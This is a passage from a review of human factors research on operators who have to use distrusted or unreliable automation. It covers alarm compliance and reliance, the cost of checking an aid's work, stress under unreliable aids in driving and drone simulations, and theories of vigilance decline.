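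Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability*, tested how 138 students responded to alarms during a demanding manual task. Depending on the student, 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. Most students answered roughly the same percentage of alarms as were true, a pattern known as probability matching. Only about one in ten followed the more rational strategy of answering every alarm when most were true or none when most were false.

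Probability matching wastes information. Suppose that 75 of 100 alarms are true and an operator who can't tell true alarms from false ones answers 75. On average, the operator answers 56 of the true alarms and misses 19. Answering all 100 would catch every true alarm but would include 25 wasted responses. If 25 of the 100 are true and the operator answers 25, they catch about 6 true alarms and again miss about 19.

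Unlike many real operators, the students in that experiment could not check whether an alarm was true. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, tested how much being able to check matters in four experiments with 256 people. Participants did several tasks at once, including a quality-control task with an alarm. The share of alarms that were true ranged from 10% to 90%.

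In experiments by Manzey and colleagues, when participants could not check the alarms and no more than half were true, most left a substantial number unanswered, which is known as the cry-wolf effect. The effect was much smaller when participants could compare an alarm with the raw data, even though each check took time from another task. It stayed small when checking took more effort, but adding a further task changed the result. The researchers had expected the added task to make people go back to obeying or ignoring alarms without checking them.

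These experiments suggest that the cry-wolf effect depends heavily on whether operators have the means and the time to check. That may explain why air traffic controllers seem to resist it. In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues examined radar records of 497 alerts at five US facilities. Each alert warned that two aircraft were about to come too close, and 47% were false. Facilities with more false alerts did not have more unanswered alerts, which suggests that false alerts had not taught controllers to ignore true ones.

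Controllers can see both aircraft on the radar screen, so they can judge an alert for themselves, as Manzey and colleagues' participants could when they had the raw data. Training and the consequences of a collision probably matter too. The comparison covers only five facilities, which differ in more than their false alerts, but it does show that frequent false alarms don't always make professionals unresponsive. A nurse with six other patients may find alerts harder to check than a controller does, since checking one can mean walking to another room.

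If a policy requires nurses to answer every alert, as in Modesto, a cry-wolf effect would appear as late or hasty evaluations.

### Compliance and reliance

Distrust of an alarm system can make operators comply less with its alerts or rely less on its silence, which signals that nothing is wrong. Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, in *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, define reliance as the tendency to refrain from action while there is no alert. An operator who complies but does not rely responds to every alarm and keeps looking for trouble when there is no alarm.

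Each kind of behaviour has a matching statistic:

Positive predictive value = true alarms ÷ all alarms

Negative predictive value = correct silences ÷ all silences

In the earlier hospital ward example, half of the 20 alerts were true, so the system's positive predictive value was 0.5. It missed no emergencies, so its negative predictive value was 1. A nurse who knew these figures would doubt each alert but feel no need to look for emergencies between alerts. If the system missed emergencies but never raised a false alarm, the nurse should trust each alert and keep looking for emergencies between them.

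In theory, false alarms should reduce compliance but not reliance, and misses should reduce reliance but not compliance. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, asked whether false alarms do more harm than misses. In the research that Manzey and colleagues review, some experiments found these separate effects, but others found that false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance.

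One possible reason is that distrust in one function of a component can spread to another function of the same component. This happened in Muir and Moray's pasteurization plant study, though the distrust did not spread to separate components. To an operator, an alarm's sound and its silence come from the same device, so someone who has answered too many false alarms may also stop trusting the silence, even if the device has never missed anything.

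Distrust may protect vigilance in only part of the operator's job. An operator who relies less on an alarm system looks for problems while it is silent, and so could catch faults that it misses. But if the same operator also complies less with its alarms, they respond to true ones more slowly or less carefully. Whether the operator does better overall depends on whether the system mainly misses faults or raises false alarms.

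### When a check is worth making

A simple calculation shows how distrust should affect checking. Let *p* be the chance that the automation is wrong about an item, *L* the loss that the operator avoids by catching the error, and *C* the cost of a check. If a check always finds the error, the operator should check when

*p* × *L* > *C*

Suppose an uncaught error wastes 10 minutes and a check takes 25 seconds. Checking saves time on average when *p*, the probability of an error, is above 25 ÷ 600, or about 4%. An operator who thinks the system errs 1% of the time should accept its output unchecked, and one who thinks it errs 40% of the time should check everything. In its simplest form, the rival account is that distrust affects checking by raising the operator's estimate of *p*.

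The same rule shows how the rival account can fail. *C* includes whatever the operator leaves undone to make the check. When the workload is light, that may be nothing. When work is piling up, 25 seconds spent checking one item are taken from another, so *C* can exceed *p* × *L* even if the operator is just as suspicious as before. A hurried check that finds only half of the errors also has only half the benefit.

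*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* applies similar reasoning to a flight simulation in which one of several tasks was automated. It assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention and calculates which way has the lowest penalty. The best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. Despite the apparent conflict, this result fits the rule if a glance takes so little time and effort that it is worth taking at every level of reliability in the simulation. Reliability should affect the best strategy when checks take much more time or effort.

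Extreme distrust of alarms can reduce checking. An operator who believes that 90% of alarms are false can ignore them all and expect to be right nine times in ten, as can one who believes that 90% are true and obeys them all. Because neither has much doubt about what to do, Manzey and colleagues expected people to check most when about half the alarms were true. This reasoning treats a missed alarm and a wasted response as equally bad. On a hospital ward a missed emergency is far worse, so a nurse may have good reason to check an alert that is 90% likely to be false.

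### A case in which distrust is not enough

Operators who distrust an aid can lack the time to check all its work. In an invented example, a clerk has to process 100 items an hour. Each takes 30 seconds by hand, so the work takes 50 minutes. The clerk's employer then requires the use of an aid that processes an item in 5 seconds but gets 40% of them wrong. Checking an item takes 25 seconds and always reveals any error, and redoing a wrong item takes another 30 seconds.

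| Task | Items | Seconds each | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the aid | 100 | 5 | 8 min 20 s |
| Checking its output | 100 | 25 | 41 min 40 s |
| Redoing wrong items | 40 | 30 | 20 min |
| **All work with the aid** | | | **70 min** |

The clerk knows how bad the aid is and would like to check every item, but that would take 70 minutes and only 60 are available. Each unchecked item saves 25 seconds of checking and an average of 12 seconds of redoing (40% of 30), or 37 seconds in total. The clerk still distrusts the aid as much as at the start of the hour, but has to let about 16 items through unchecked to save 10 minutes, and about 6 of them will be wrong.

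A clerk with a free choice would switch the aid off and finish in 50 minutes. Being forced to use the aid removes that option, which is enough to leave items unchecked even if the clerk is not stressed, bored or tired. An employer who saw 16 unchecked items might conclude that the clerk had become complacent and order more vigilance, but the clerk would still have only an hour.

A more accurate aid would reduce the time spent redoing errors, but it would save no time over working by hand if the clerk still checked everything. With an error rate of 20%, checking everything and redoing the errors would take an hour. With no errors, each item would still take 5 seconds to run and 25 to check, the same 30 seconds as doing it by hand. The aid saves time only if the clerk trusts it enough to accept some of its output without checking.

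If the employer insists on a check of every item, the clerk can fit the work into the hour by cutting each check from 25 seconds to 19. But if a check needs 25 seconds, the shorter ones will miss some errors. The records would show 100 checks an hour, and nobody could tell from them which errors were missed.

Real operators have some advantages over this clerk. They often recognize which kinds of item a system gets wrong, as Bhana's pilots did with mode changes, and can focus their checks where errors are likely. They can also fall behind and catch up later. But if errors come in bursts, or if the work lasts eight hours instead of one, the shortage of time could be worse than the averages indicate.

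### Rail signallers and Army aviators

Two studies of experienced professionals suggest that distrust does not reliably predict what operators do. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), in *Understanding Is Key*, observed 21 British rail signallers who worked with Automatic Route Setting, which sets train routes according to the timetable. Signallers can switch the system off but rarely do. More often they step in briefly, by setting a route before the system does or by disabling the system on one section of track.

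An observer recorded each signaller's activity every five seconds for 90 minutes, in 24 sessions across four signalling centres. Afterwards, the signallers rated their agreement with 19 statements about the system, including "I trust ARS". On average they spent 48% of the time purely monitoring, 9% intervening and 22% on things unrelated to signalling, such as conversation. Monitoring ranged from 16% of the time to 73%, and individuals differed widely even at the same workstation with nearly identical traffic.

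Balfe and colleagues expected signallers with less trust to monitor more. They excluded repeat sessions and two sessions with serious disruption, which left 19 signallers. Those who monitored a lot reported no less trust than those who monitored little. But the comparison was between six people and eight, and groups that small give a good chance of detecting only a very large difference, of about 1.6 standard deviations. The result does not rule out an effect the size of the one Manchon and colleagues found among drivers.

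Signallers who seldom intervened agreed more strongly than frequent interveners that they trusted the system, could rely on it and understood how it worked. Balfe and colleagues compared many statements across three kinds of activity, so a few differences could have arisen by chance, but these two groups differed on seven statements. Signallers may intervene because they distrust the system, or they may never learn to trust it because they intervene before they can see what it would have done.

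If distrust does cause the interventions, these signallers dealt with it by doing part of the job themselves. They could prevent mistakes, so they did not need to watch the screen to catch them. Operators who are compelled to use automation may not be allowed to do this. The Washington train controllers, for example, lacked permission to let drivers brake by hand, and watching more closely would not have changed that.

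In the other study, *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025), trust did not even predict whether people used the automation. Seventeen US Army aviators used a simulator with four simultaneous tasks, such as tracking a target and managing fuel-like resources. They could turn on automation for any task at any time, and received a prompt to do so when their performance slipped. They completed four trials of about five minutes each, two with automation that was 70% reliable and two with automation that was 90% reliable.

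The aviators rated their general trust in automation beforehand and their trust in this system after every trial. Neither rating predicted how long they kept the automation on (all *p* values were above 0.48), and neither did the automation's reliability. Ranes and colleagues call time with the automation on "reliance" and acceptance of a prompt "compliance", but these terms have different meanings in research on alarms. Their study measured how long the aviators used the automation and not how closely they watched it.

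With only 17 participants, the study could easily have missed a modest effect of trust, and five minutes gave them little time to learn whether a system was 70% or 90% reliable. The study still found other effects. Aviators turned on the automation themselves more often for tracking and resource management, which need continual adjustment, than for communications or system monitoring. They were also more likely to accept a prompt when their workload felt heavier, which fits Patton's suggestion about very hard tasks.

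The automation helped aviators perform the task, and their scores rose by about one point for every additional 10% of the time it was on. Yet they did not report a lower workload when they used it more. Ranes and colleagues suggest that the aviators kept monitoring the automation even when it was working well, which would have offset the effort it saved. The researchers recorded eye movements but did not include them in this analysis, so this explanation remains untested.

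## How stress builds up under unreliable automation

Supervising a machine that may be wrong takes effort. According to the pessimistic account of distrusted automation, operators who cannot stop using such a machine become distressed, and their distress leads them to withdraw. The evidence that they become distressed is mixed. People report a higher workload when they distrust automation and when it is unreliable, but distress seems to rise mainly when they have more to do than they can manage.

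### Demands and the means of coping

Psychologists long explained the effects of stress in terms of arousal. The 1908 Yerkes-Dodson law holds that people perform best when moderately aroused and worse when too relaxed or too agitated. *The Impact of Automation and Stress on Human Performance in UAV Operation* (Lin, 2017) sets out several objections, including that researchers can fit a hump-shaped curve to almost any results, which makes the law hard to disprove, and that extreme arousal often harms performance less than the law predicts.

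Many researchers now prefer the transactional model of stress that Richard Lazarus and Susan Folkman published in 1984. In this model, a situation is stressful when a person judges that it will strain or exceed their ability to cope, so the same alert can distress one nurse but not another. The psychologist Gerald Matthews applied the idea to performance at work, where people judge whether they can keep up a standard they find acceptable.

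The model includes three ways of coping. Task-focused coping means acting on the situation, emotion-focused coping means rethinking one's attitude to it, and avoidance means trying to escape it, if only mentally. Switching off an unreliable machine is task-focused coping. Operators who aren't allowed to do that can still check the machine's work if they have time. If they don't, they may have little choice but to care less or think about something else.

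In the transactional model, distress depends on whether the demands seem manageable, so harder work is not always more distressing. Lin describes an experiment in which operators had a higher workload and performed worse when their drones were harder to maneuver, but were no more distressed.

In 1979, the sociologist Robert Karasek published the demand-control model, which applies a similar idea to whole jobs. It classifies jobs by their demands and by how much say workers have in how they meet them.

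| | Little control | Much control |
|---|---|---|
| **Low demands** | Passive job | Low-strain job |
| **High demands** | High-strain job | Active job |

Karasek expected the most psychological strain in jobs with high demands and little control. Researchers still dispute whether control reduces the effect of high demands or has a separate benefit.

Responsibility can add to a job's demands, although it is not one of Karasek's two dimensions. In air traffic control, according to *A multimodal and signals fusion approach*, high demand usually goes with high responsibility, while stress depends partly on the time available, team support and control over how one plans and does the work. An operator who answers for a machine's errors but cannot switch it off has responsibility without much control, whereas a passenger on an automated train has neither.

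Under Karasek's model, being made to use distrusted automation should be most stressful when the operator is busy. A nurse who has to answer doubtful alerts has something close to a passive job on a quiet night, but a high-strain job when six patients all need attention.

### Effort, arousal and frustration in drivers

In *Effects of automation trust in drivers’ visual distraction during automation* (2021), drivers with low trust in the automation reported a higher workload than drivers with high trust (an average rating of 4.88 against 4.24, p = 0.032). Almost nine-tenths of this difference came from two of the six questions, on mental demand (5.58 against 3.83) and effort (5.63 against 3.96). The difference in frustration could be due to chance (7.21 against 6.63, p = 0.205).

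This result is about distrust itself, because the researchers compared people by how much they trusted their car, not by how reliable it was. It fits the rival account at least as well as the pessimistic one, because drivers who keep checking the road have to think more and try harder but can do so without being upset.

Physical measures show a similar pattern. Electrodermal activity is a change in how well the skin conducts electricity, caused by sweating. In *Gaze behaviour and electrodermal activity* (2019), drivers with more trust in an automated car had lower electrodermal activity and watched the road less. In a driving simulator study of 28 people, Erno and colleagues found more physiological stress during automated driving than during manual driving, and more still in people with low trust.

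Sweat and heart rate do not distinguish fear from concentration. A distrustful driver with raised skin conductance may be distressed or just paying attention, and the drivers with higher skin conductance also watched the road more. These signals are also weak outside the laboratory. In recordings of drivers using automation on public roads, skin conductance responded to risky events more clearly than heart rate or pupil size did, but researchers could tell even that response from the driver's normal level less than half of the time.

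Automation can be frustrating even when it makes the work easier. In two simulator experiments, drivers had to step in about once every three minutes. They reported less effort and physical demand with automation, but found automated speed control more frustrating than controlling the speed themselves. Other research suggests that automation is especially frustrating when people cannot override it. This is directly relevant to operators who are made to use automation, although frustration does not necessarily mean distress.

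### Supervising a Tesla on the motorway

Supervising imperfect automation is not always stressful. In *Acclimatizing to automation*, Heikoop, de Winter and colleagues studied nine employees of a car company who had advanced driver training but had never used Tesla's Autopilot. Each made two motorway drives of about 32 minutes, following a lead car in a Tesla that steered itself and controlled its own speed. On one drive they were also asked to press a button whenever they passed under a bridge, and they did so for 88% of the bridges.

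The drivers' average workload was only 21 out of 100 on the first drive and fell to 16 on the second. Their average heart rate fell from 71 to 66 beats a minute, and eight of the nine had a lower heart rate on the second drive. Compared with before the experiment, distress was 0.38 standard deviations higher after the first drive and 0.34 lower after the second. Without one driver, the initial rise would have been about 0.09 standard deviations.

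Heikoop and colleagues had no manual drive for comparison, and heart rate tends to fall over time in ordinary driving too, so they could not tell how much of the change was due to automation. They also considered their nine participants too few for significance tests. A safety driver sat beside each participant, which may have reassured them.

These drivers could also take over when they doubted the car, although the researchers encouraged them to stay in automated mode. They took control 13 times, only twice because they did not trust Autopilot to perform correctly. Skilled people who mostly trust a system and can override it may therefore find it easy to supervise, which does not conflict with Erno and colleagues' finding about people with low trust.

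Experience and traffic also seem to affect workload. Heikoop and colleagues cite an earlier road study of 15 drivers, in which those who had never driven a Tesla rated their workload at 25 out of 100 on an empty highway and 43 on a busy city ring road. Those with experience of the car rated it at 10 and 24. In the transactional model's terms, the ring road was more demanding, and the experienced drivers had more resources for coping with it. But people who dislike a car's automation may avoid gaining experience with it, so the experienced drivers may have been more comfortable with it from the start.

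### Two hours with an aid that is often wrong

Drone simulations provide more detailed evidence on stress and unreliable aids. Lin describes a simulator in which one person supervises four drones with the help of automation. In a two-hour experiment with it, researchers randomly assigned 131 psychology students to an aid that was right either 60% or 86.7% of the time. They kept the work slow, at about two tasks a minute, to study fatigue from long, undemanding monitoring.

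Two kinds of task had top priority:

- *Image analysis* was a counting task. Each picture contained 19 to 26 green shapes, and the student had to say how many were diamonds. The aid highlighted one of eight possible answers.
- *Weapon release* was harder. The aid marked tanks in a photograph as enemies and recommended whether to authorize a strike. The student had to check that it had marked the right tanks, although friendly and enemy tanks differed only slightly in shape and gun length.

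The students had 30 seconds for a counting image and 20 seconds for a weapon image. They had to confirm or change each recommendation. They also had smaller jobs, such as clicking on unidentified aircraft and answering questions in a chat window.

Over the two hours, 60 images of each kind appeared. The better aid was wrong about 16 times, or once every seven and a half minutes, and the worse aid about 48 times, or once every two and a half minutes. The researchers chose these levels because a review of 20 studies had found that an aid less than about 70% reliable was worse than no aid. The students with the worse aid were therefore working with an aid they might have done better without, which resembles compelled use.

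Across both groups, students' task engagement fell by 1.31 standard deviations during the session, which is a very large drop. The aid's reliability did not significantly affect the size of the drop, so the session's length and monotony are a better explanation for it than the aid's errors.

The worse aid did increase workload. Students who used it rated their workload at 39.7 out of 100 on average, compared with 32.3 for those with the better aid. Both averages are below the midpoint of the scale, so even the students who had to correct an error every few minutes did not find the work very demanding.

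Worry rose by about half a standard deviation in students with the worse aid and did not change detectably in the others. Lin notes that worry usually falls during a task, because people turn their attention from private concerns to the work. The students with the worse aid may instead have been dwelling on its mistakes or their own, or their minds may have wandered.

Distress did not change significantly in either group, although the students had to use a bad aid for two hours and the pessimistic account predicts distress in that situation. In an earlier vigilance experiment, in which people watched for changes on a map, distress had risen by almost one standard deviation within an hour. A light workload may have protected the students, since they usually had time to deal with the errors. They also had little to lose, because they were taking part for course credit and a mistake would harm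 no real person.

### Accuracy over the two hours

Accuracy was higher with the better aid on both tasks and varied a lot during the session. The table gives the change in each group's accuracy from its first 15 minutes, in standard deviations.

| Minutes | Counting, 86.7% aid | Counting, 60% aid | Weapons, 86.7% aid | Weapons, 60% aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15–30 | −0.49 | −0.95 | −0.79 | −0.29 |
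| 30–45 | +0.37 | −0.28 | −0.01 | +0.05 |
| 45–60 | −0.81 | −1.05 | −0.09 | −0.62 |
| 60–75 | −0.07 | −0.40 | −0.47 | −0.53 |
| 75–90 | +0.20 | −0.10 | −1.02 | −1.04 |
| 90–105 | +0.18 | −0.39 | −0.37 | −1.99 |
| 105–120 | +0.28 | +0.11 | +0.12 | +0.17 |

Some of this movement probably has nothing to do with the students' state. Only seven to nine images of each kind appeared in each 15-minute period, so one mistake could change a student's accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. Both groups did worse at counting in the second and fourth periods, which suggests that the images in those periods were harder. The weapon images shown between 75 and 90 minutes may also have been harder, since accuracy in both groups was then about one standard deviation below its starting level.

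The groups differed most on the weapon task between 90 and 105 minutes, when accuracy was almost two standard deviations below its starting level with the worse aid but only 0.37 below it with the better one. The way accuracy on this task changed over the whole session also differed significantly between the groups. The harmful combination seems to have been a difficult task, a poor aid and more than an hour of work.

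In the last 15 minutes, accuracy recovered fully in both groups. The students could see on the map that the drones were nearing the end of their routes, and the researchers suggest this prompted a final burst of effort. People who had completely run out of attention could hardly have recovered so quickly, so some of the earlier decline was probably due to low motivation, though true depletion may have contributed.

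### Why the students used the aid less

The researchers expected tired students to save effort by accepting more recommendations. On the weapon task, students accepted fewer as time passed, and acceptance fell faster with the worse aid. On the counting task, their dependence on the aid showed no clear trend. At first the students accepted more recommendations than the aid's accuracy justified, and by the end they accepted fewer than it justified.

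One explanation is that judging the aid was an extra task, which tired students may have dropped by ignoring its recommendation and looking only at the picture. Another is that the students lost trust in the aid as they noticed its errors. The researchers did not measure trust during the experiment, so they could not tell these explanations apart.

Operators can depend less on an aid without being more alert. Suppose an operator doing a yes-or-no task overrides one recommendation in five at random. If the aid is right 86.7% of the time, the operator's accuracy drops to 72%, but if it is right 60% of the time, accuracy drops only to 56%. Overriding helps only if the operator can tell which recommendations are wrong. The students' accuracy on the weapon task did not improve as they overrode more recommendations, which suggests that growing suspicion had not made them better at finding errors.

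Students left more images unopened after the first 45 minutes, but the groups with the better and worse aids did not differ significantly in this.

### When distress helps and when it harms

Average distress did not change, but some students were more distressed than others. On the weapon task, students who were more distressed at the end tended to have been more accurate in the second hour if they had the better aid and less accurate if they had the worse one.

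A theory by Michael Eysenck and Nazanin Derakshan may explain this. Anxious people often try harder, which can improve their performance on easy tasks. But anxiety also interferes with executive control, the mental process that directs attention and blocks distractions. People need this control most when they coordinate several tasks.

With the better aid, about 8 of the 60 weapon recommendations were wrong, and a tense student who made an extra effort had plenty of time to look for them. With the worse aid, 24 were wrong, so the student could hardly rely on any recommendation and had to judge almost every picture unaided while keeping up with the other tasks. The harm to executive control could then outweigh the benefit of trying harder.

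Poor performance could also have caused the distress. The students rated their distress after the mission, when those with the worse aid may have been upset because they knew they had done badly. With the better aid, students who cared most about doing well may have been both more tense and more accurate. The researchers also wrote that distressed students left more images unopened, but the coefficients they reported have the opposite sign, so it is unclear what they found.

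The experiment tests the pessimistic account only indirectly, because it varied the aid's reliability and not the students' trust in it, although people in pilot tests noticed the difference in reliability. Every student also had to use the aid, so the experiment shows how people fare with a poor aid compared with a better one, but not how much worry or workload they would have avoided by switching the aid off.

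### The same simulator with a heavier load

Lin used the simulator to study overload. All 101 students worked for one hour with an aid that was right 80% of the time. Some had about 6 tasks a minute and others about 14. The extra work came from minor tasks, such as comparing pairs of digits and responding to radio messages, while the number of surveillance images stayed the same.

The heavier load raised average workload from 46.2 to 57.1. It also increased distress over the hour, unlike the worse aid in the two-hour experiment. Worry fell under both loads, and there was no sign that students with the heavier load became less engaged.

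Students with a poor aid and plenty of time worried more but did not become distressed, while students with a fairly good aid and too much to do became distressed but worried less. This contrast fits Karasek's model and the transactional model, but it is only suggestive because the experiments differed in length as well as in workload and reliability. If the pattern holds, a hospital could reduce distress more by giving nurses fewer competing tasks than by making a compulsory alert system slightly more accurate.

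Students with the heavier load were less accurate on the surveillance tasks (77.1% against 80.9%) and left more images unopened (8.4 against 3.9). They also depended less on the weapon aid, accepting 70.5% of its recommendations compared with 75.4% under the lighter load. Lin, Matthews and colleagues (2019), in *Overload and automation-dependence in a multi-UAS simulation*, had expected the heavier load to increase dependence, because accepting the advice of a fairly reliable aid saves effort.

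The students would have been right 80% of the time on the weapon task if they had accepted every recommendation. Their average accuracy was 75.7%, partly because some images timed out. Conscientious students, whom an employer might see as ideal operators, were particularly likely to override the aid under the heavier load, when they most needed help. Lin and colleagues suggest that these students wanted to take charge personally.

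Giving the automation more authority did not make the students less stressed. For about half of them, the aid carried out its recommendation unless they chose a different answer in time. The others had to confirm or change each recommendation. The first group depended on the aid slightly more and left more images unopened, but their workload and distress were no lower. Lin suggests the two arrangements were too similar, or that students spent the time they saved on other tasks.

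Operators who were more distressed after the mission tended to be less accurate in this experiment, especially under the heavier load. Under that load, the correlation between distress and accuracy was −0.41 on the weapon task and −0.33 on the counting task. Under the lighter load, the correlations were −0.21 and −0.11, too weak to distinguish from zero. An aid that is right 80% of the time is not much less reliable than the better aid in the two-hour experiment, so a fairly reliable aid does not seem to protect distressed operators' accuracy when they have a lot of other work.

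Lin also measured students' distress before the mission, and it did not significantly predict their accuracy under either load. The distress that went with poor accuracy seems to have arisen during the work, and poor performance may have caused some of it. Overload could start a cycle in which mistakes cause distress and distress leads to more mistakes.

Skill may help people avoid this cycle. Students with more experience with action video games, which also require divided attention, were more accurate on the weapon task and less distressed beforehand. *Automation Reliability And Other Contextual Factors In Multi-Uav Operator Selection* links gaming expertise to lower stress and less dependence on an unreliable aid. Gaming may teach people to divide their attention, or people who already do this well may be more likely to take up gaming.

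### Trust as a missing measurement

Lin asked students how much they trusted each aid, but their answers barely predicted how much they depended on it. The correlation between trust and dependence was 0.12 for the counting aid and 0.09 for the weapon aid, and neither was significant. Lin suggests that people who are short of time and unfamiliar with a system may not consider how much they trust it before they decide. Students with heavier and lighter workloads reported similar levels of trust, so loss of trust does not explain why those with the heavier workload used the weapon aid less.

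Lin measured both trust and distress, but the dissertation compares trust with performance, personality and gaming experience, not with distress, so it doesn't show whether students who distrusted the aid were more distressed. Even a clear correlation would not have shown which came first, because the students answered both sets of questions after the mission.

Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, asked people to rate their workload, fatigue, trust and engagement periodically during a simulated air traffic control task. With repeated ratings like these, researchers can check whether an operator's trust falls before or after their workload rises. To test the pessimistic account, they would also need to measure distress and include a group free to work without the automation.

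Stress can also change how people use automation. In *Stress and Motivation on Reliance Decisions with Automation*, Mcguire and Bernkopf induced stress in some participants with a standard laboratory procedure. The participants then learned patterns with advice from two AI partners, one reliable and one unreliable. Stress affected their decisions about whether to follow the reliable partner but had little or no effect with the unreliable one. Motivated participants under stress took the longest to decide. People generally took longer to reject advice than to accept it, especially when it came from the reliable partner. Operators who have to override a machine under pressure may therefore take longer to act when they have little time.

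## How operators disengage and start to miss signals

In the pessimistic account of distrusted automation, operators who can't get away from a system they expect to fail eventually put less effort into watching it and then miss its errors. Observers detect fewer signals over time even when they have no reason for distrust, and psychologists disagree about why. Each of the four main explanations implies something different about an operator who has to use a system they distrust.

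### Running out of attention

Resource theory holds that people have a limited supply of attention and that watching for rare signals uses it up faster than it recovers, so people miss more of them. Helton and Russell (2015) stress that this supply consists of specific mental capacities closely related to working memory (the ability to hold information in mind for a few seconds), not the willpower a person might need for any boring job.

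Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews (2008) reviewed the research and concluded that vigilance tasks are demanding. Observers rate the workload as high, and they become less engaged and more distressed, especially when the task is difficult. Psychologists had previously thought that these tasks demanded little and that observers missed signals because they became drowsy.

Measurements of blood flow in the brain support the theory without relying on self-reports. Active brain tissue produces carbon dioxide, which widens blood vessels and speeds up the flow. *Cerebral Hemodynamics and Vigilance Performance* (Warm, Matthews and Parasuraman, 2009) describes experiments that tracked this speed with ultrasound. In one, people judged the lengths of lines for 30 minutes. Blood flowed faster in those who compared the lines with a remembered standard than in those who compared two lines on the screen. In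 both groups, the flow slowed as they detected fewer signals. It stayed steady in people who looked at the same lines without a task.

Slower blood flow does not prove that the supply of attention is running out, because blood flow would presumably also slow in people who had stopped trying. In a 12-minute task, observers missed more signals as time passed even though their blood flow did not change, perhaps because it takes longer than that to respond.

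In another of these experiments, which resembles work with an unreliable aid, people spent 40 minutes watching a simulated air traffic display for aircraft on a collision course. Some heard a voice say "look" when a collision course was about to appear. This cue was right 100%, 80% or 40% of the time, and the researchers told each group how reliable its cue was. Detection stayed steady only in the group with the perfect cue. By the end, that group detected the most signals, followed by the 80% group, the 40% group and a group with no cue. When the aircraft were hard to see, blood flow on the right side of the brain followed the same order.

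In the experiment, people with a perfect cue could rest until they heard it, while everyone else had to keep watching. Resource theory therefore predicts that operators who doubt an aid lose the rest it could give them, so they may detect more errors early in a shift and fewer later. The experiment varied the cue's reliability, not people's trust in it, but someone who wrongly distrusted a perfect cue would presumably lose the same rest.

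### Going through the motions

In 1997, the psychologist Ian Robertson and colleagues proposed that repetitive work becomes mindless, and that observers miss signals because they slip into a routine and withdraw effort without deciding to. The group designed a task to encourage this, in which people press a key for every ordinary event and hold back when they see a signal.

If people do such a task mindlessly, it should feel easier than an ordinary vigilance task. Grier, Warm and colleagues tested this in *The Vigilance Decrement Reflects Limitations in Effortful Attention, Not Mindlessness*. They had 64 students inspect pictures of electronic parts for 50 minutes. A new part appeared every three seconds, and 5% were damaged. Half the students pressed a key for damaged parts, and the other half for good ones.

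Detection fell in both groups, and both rated their workload high, with almost identical averages. By the end, both groups were more distressed and less engaged than the questionnaire's norms, and worried more about their performance than they had at the start. Detection fell less among students who pressed for good parts, but they wrongly rejected 15.8% of good parts, compared with 3.0% in the other group.

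Grier and colleagues concluded that observers work hard throughout. Their evidence makes it unlikely that people coast through a whole session, but it does not rule out lapses of a few seconds at a time during 50 minutes of mostly hard work. Watching something dull can also take effort, so a high workload rating may partly reflect a struggle against boredom. Only 16 students in each group filled in each questionnaire, too few to reveal a modest difference.

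If the mindlessness account is right, requiring operators to respond to everything could itself be harmful. A nurse who has to acknowledge every alert might start doing it automatically, even if they distrust the system, unless that distrust interrupts the routine.

### Saving effort

In Robert Hockey's theory of effort regulation, also from 1997, people have more control over how much their performance declines. They compare their performance with a standard they have set themselves. When they fall short, they can try harder, which causes strain and fatigue, or they can lower the standard. Detection may therefore fall because observers who could still make the effort no longer think it is worthwhile. The late recovery in the two-hour drone simulation, when students could see that the end was near, fits this theory better than it fits depletion.

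Effort regulation is the explanation closest to the pessimistic account. It implies distrustful operators will work hard as long as the effort seems worthwhile, and will lower their standards when the strain becomes too great. They are likely to keep up their performance on the parts of the job that matter most to them or to their supervisors. A nurse might still answer every alert on time but look less carefully for problems that raised no alert.

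*Active and Passive Fatigue in Simulated Driving* (Saxby and colleagues, 2013) suggests that strain and withdrawal often have different causes. Its two driving experiments compared active fatigue, which comes from continual demands, with passive fatigue, which comes from long monitoring with little to do. Gusts of wind that drivers had to steer against produced the active fatigue, and full automation produced the passive fatigue. One experiment measured how 108 students felt, and the other measured how 168 students drove.

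Drivers with active fatigue were distressed and overloaded, and they tried harder to cope. Drivers with passive fatigue became much less engaged and found the drive less of a challenge. In an emergency, only passive fatigue slowed drivers' braking and steering, and it made a crash more likely.

These results fit poorly with the pessimistic account, in which distress leads to disengagement. The distressed drivers made more effort, and the drivers whose engagement collapsed had too little to do. But a simulated drive is much shorter than years in a job, and people who cope with distress by trying harder may eventually give up.

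How often the system fails may therefore matter as much as whether the operator trusts it. A system that needs constant correction is like the gusts of wind, tiring but hard to ignore. If the system almost never fails, as with the full automation, even an operator who distrusts it has nothing to do, and passive fatigue could still set in.

### Drifting into thought

Thomson, Besner and Smilek set out a fourth explanation in *A Resource-Control Account of Sustained Attention*. They argue that neither monotony nor depletion explains all the findings, and they combine two theories of mind wandering, which means thinking about something other than the task. Their explanation has four steps:

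1. The total amount of attention stays the same throughout the task.
2. People's attention naturally drifts towards their own concerns, so they need executive control to keep it on the task.
3. Executive control weakens as time passes, and more attention goes to unrelated thoughts.
4. Detection falls once the task gets less attention than it needs.

The fourth step means that mind wandering can be harmless. *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* lists among the theory's main claims that people can think about other things without doing worse if the task does not need all their attention. An operator whose mind wanders during a quiet hour may miss nothing until something difficult happens.

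Two findings fit the theory. According to *Vigilance decrement and mind-wandering in sustained attention tasks*, people typically make more errors and report more mind wandering as a task goes on. *A vigilance decrement comes along with an executive control decrement* found that executive control declined along with vigilance. Neither result shows which change causes the other, and fatigue could cause both.

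Attention may drift partly because people care less. *Reconceptualizing mind wandering from a switching perspective* connects the theory with falling motivation and effort. People also let their minds wander on purpose, mainly when they are not motivated to do the task. Distrust could therefore either sustain attention or weaken it. An operator who expects a failure has a reason to stay focused, while one who thinks the arrangement is pointless may choose to think about something else.

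### Mind wandering with an unreliable autopilot

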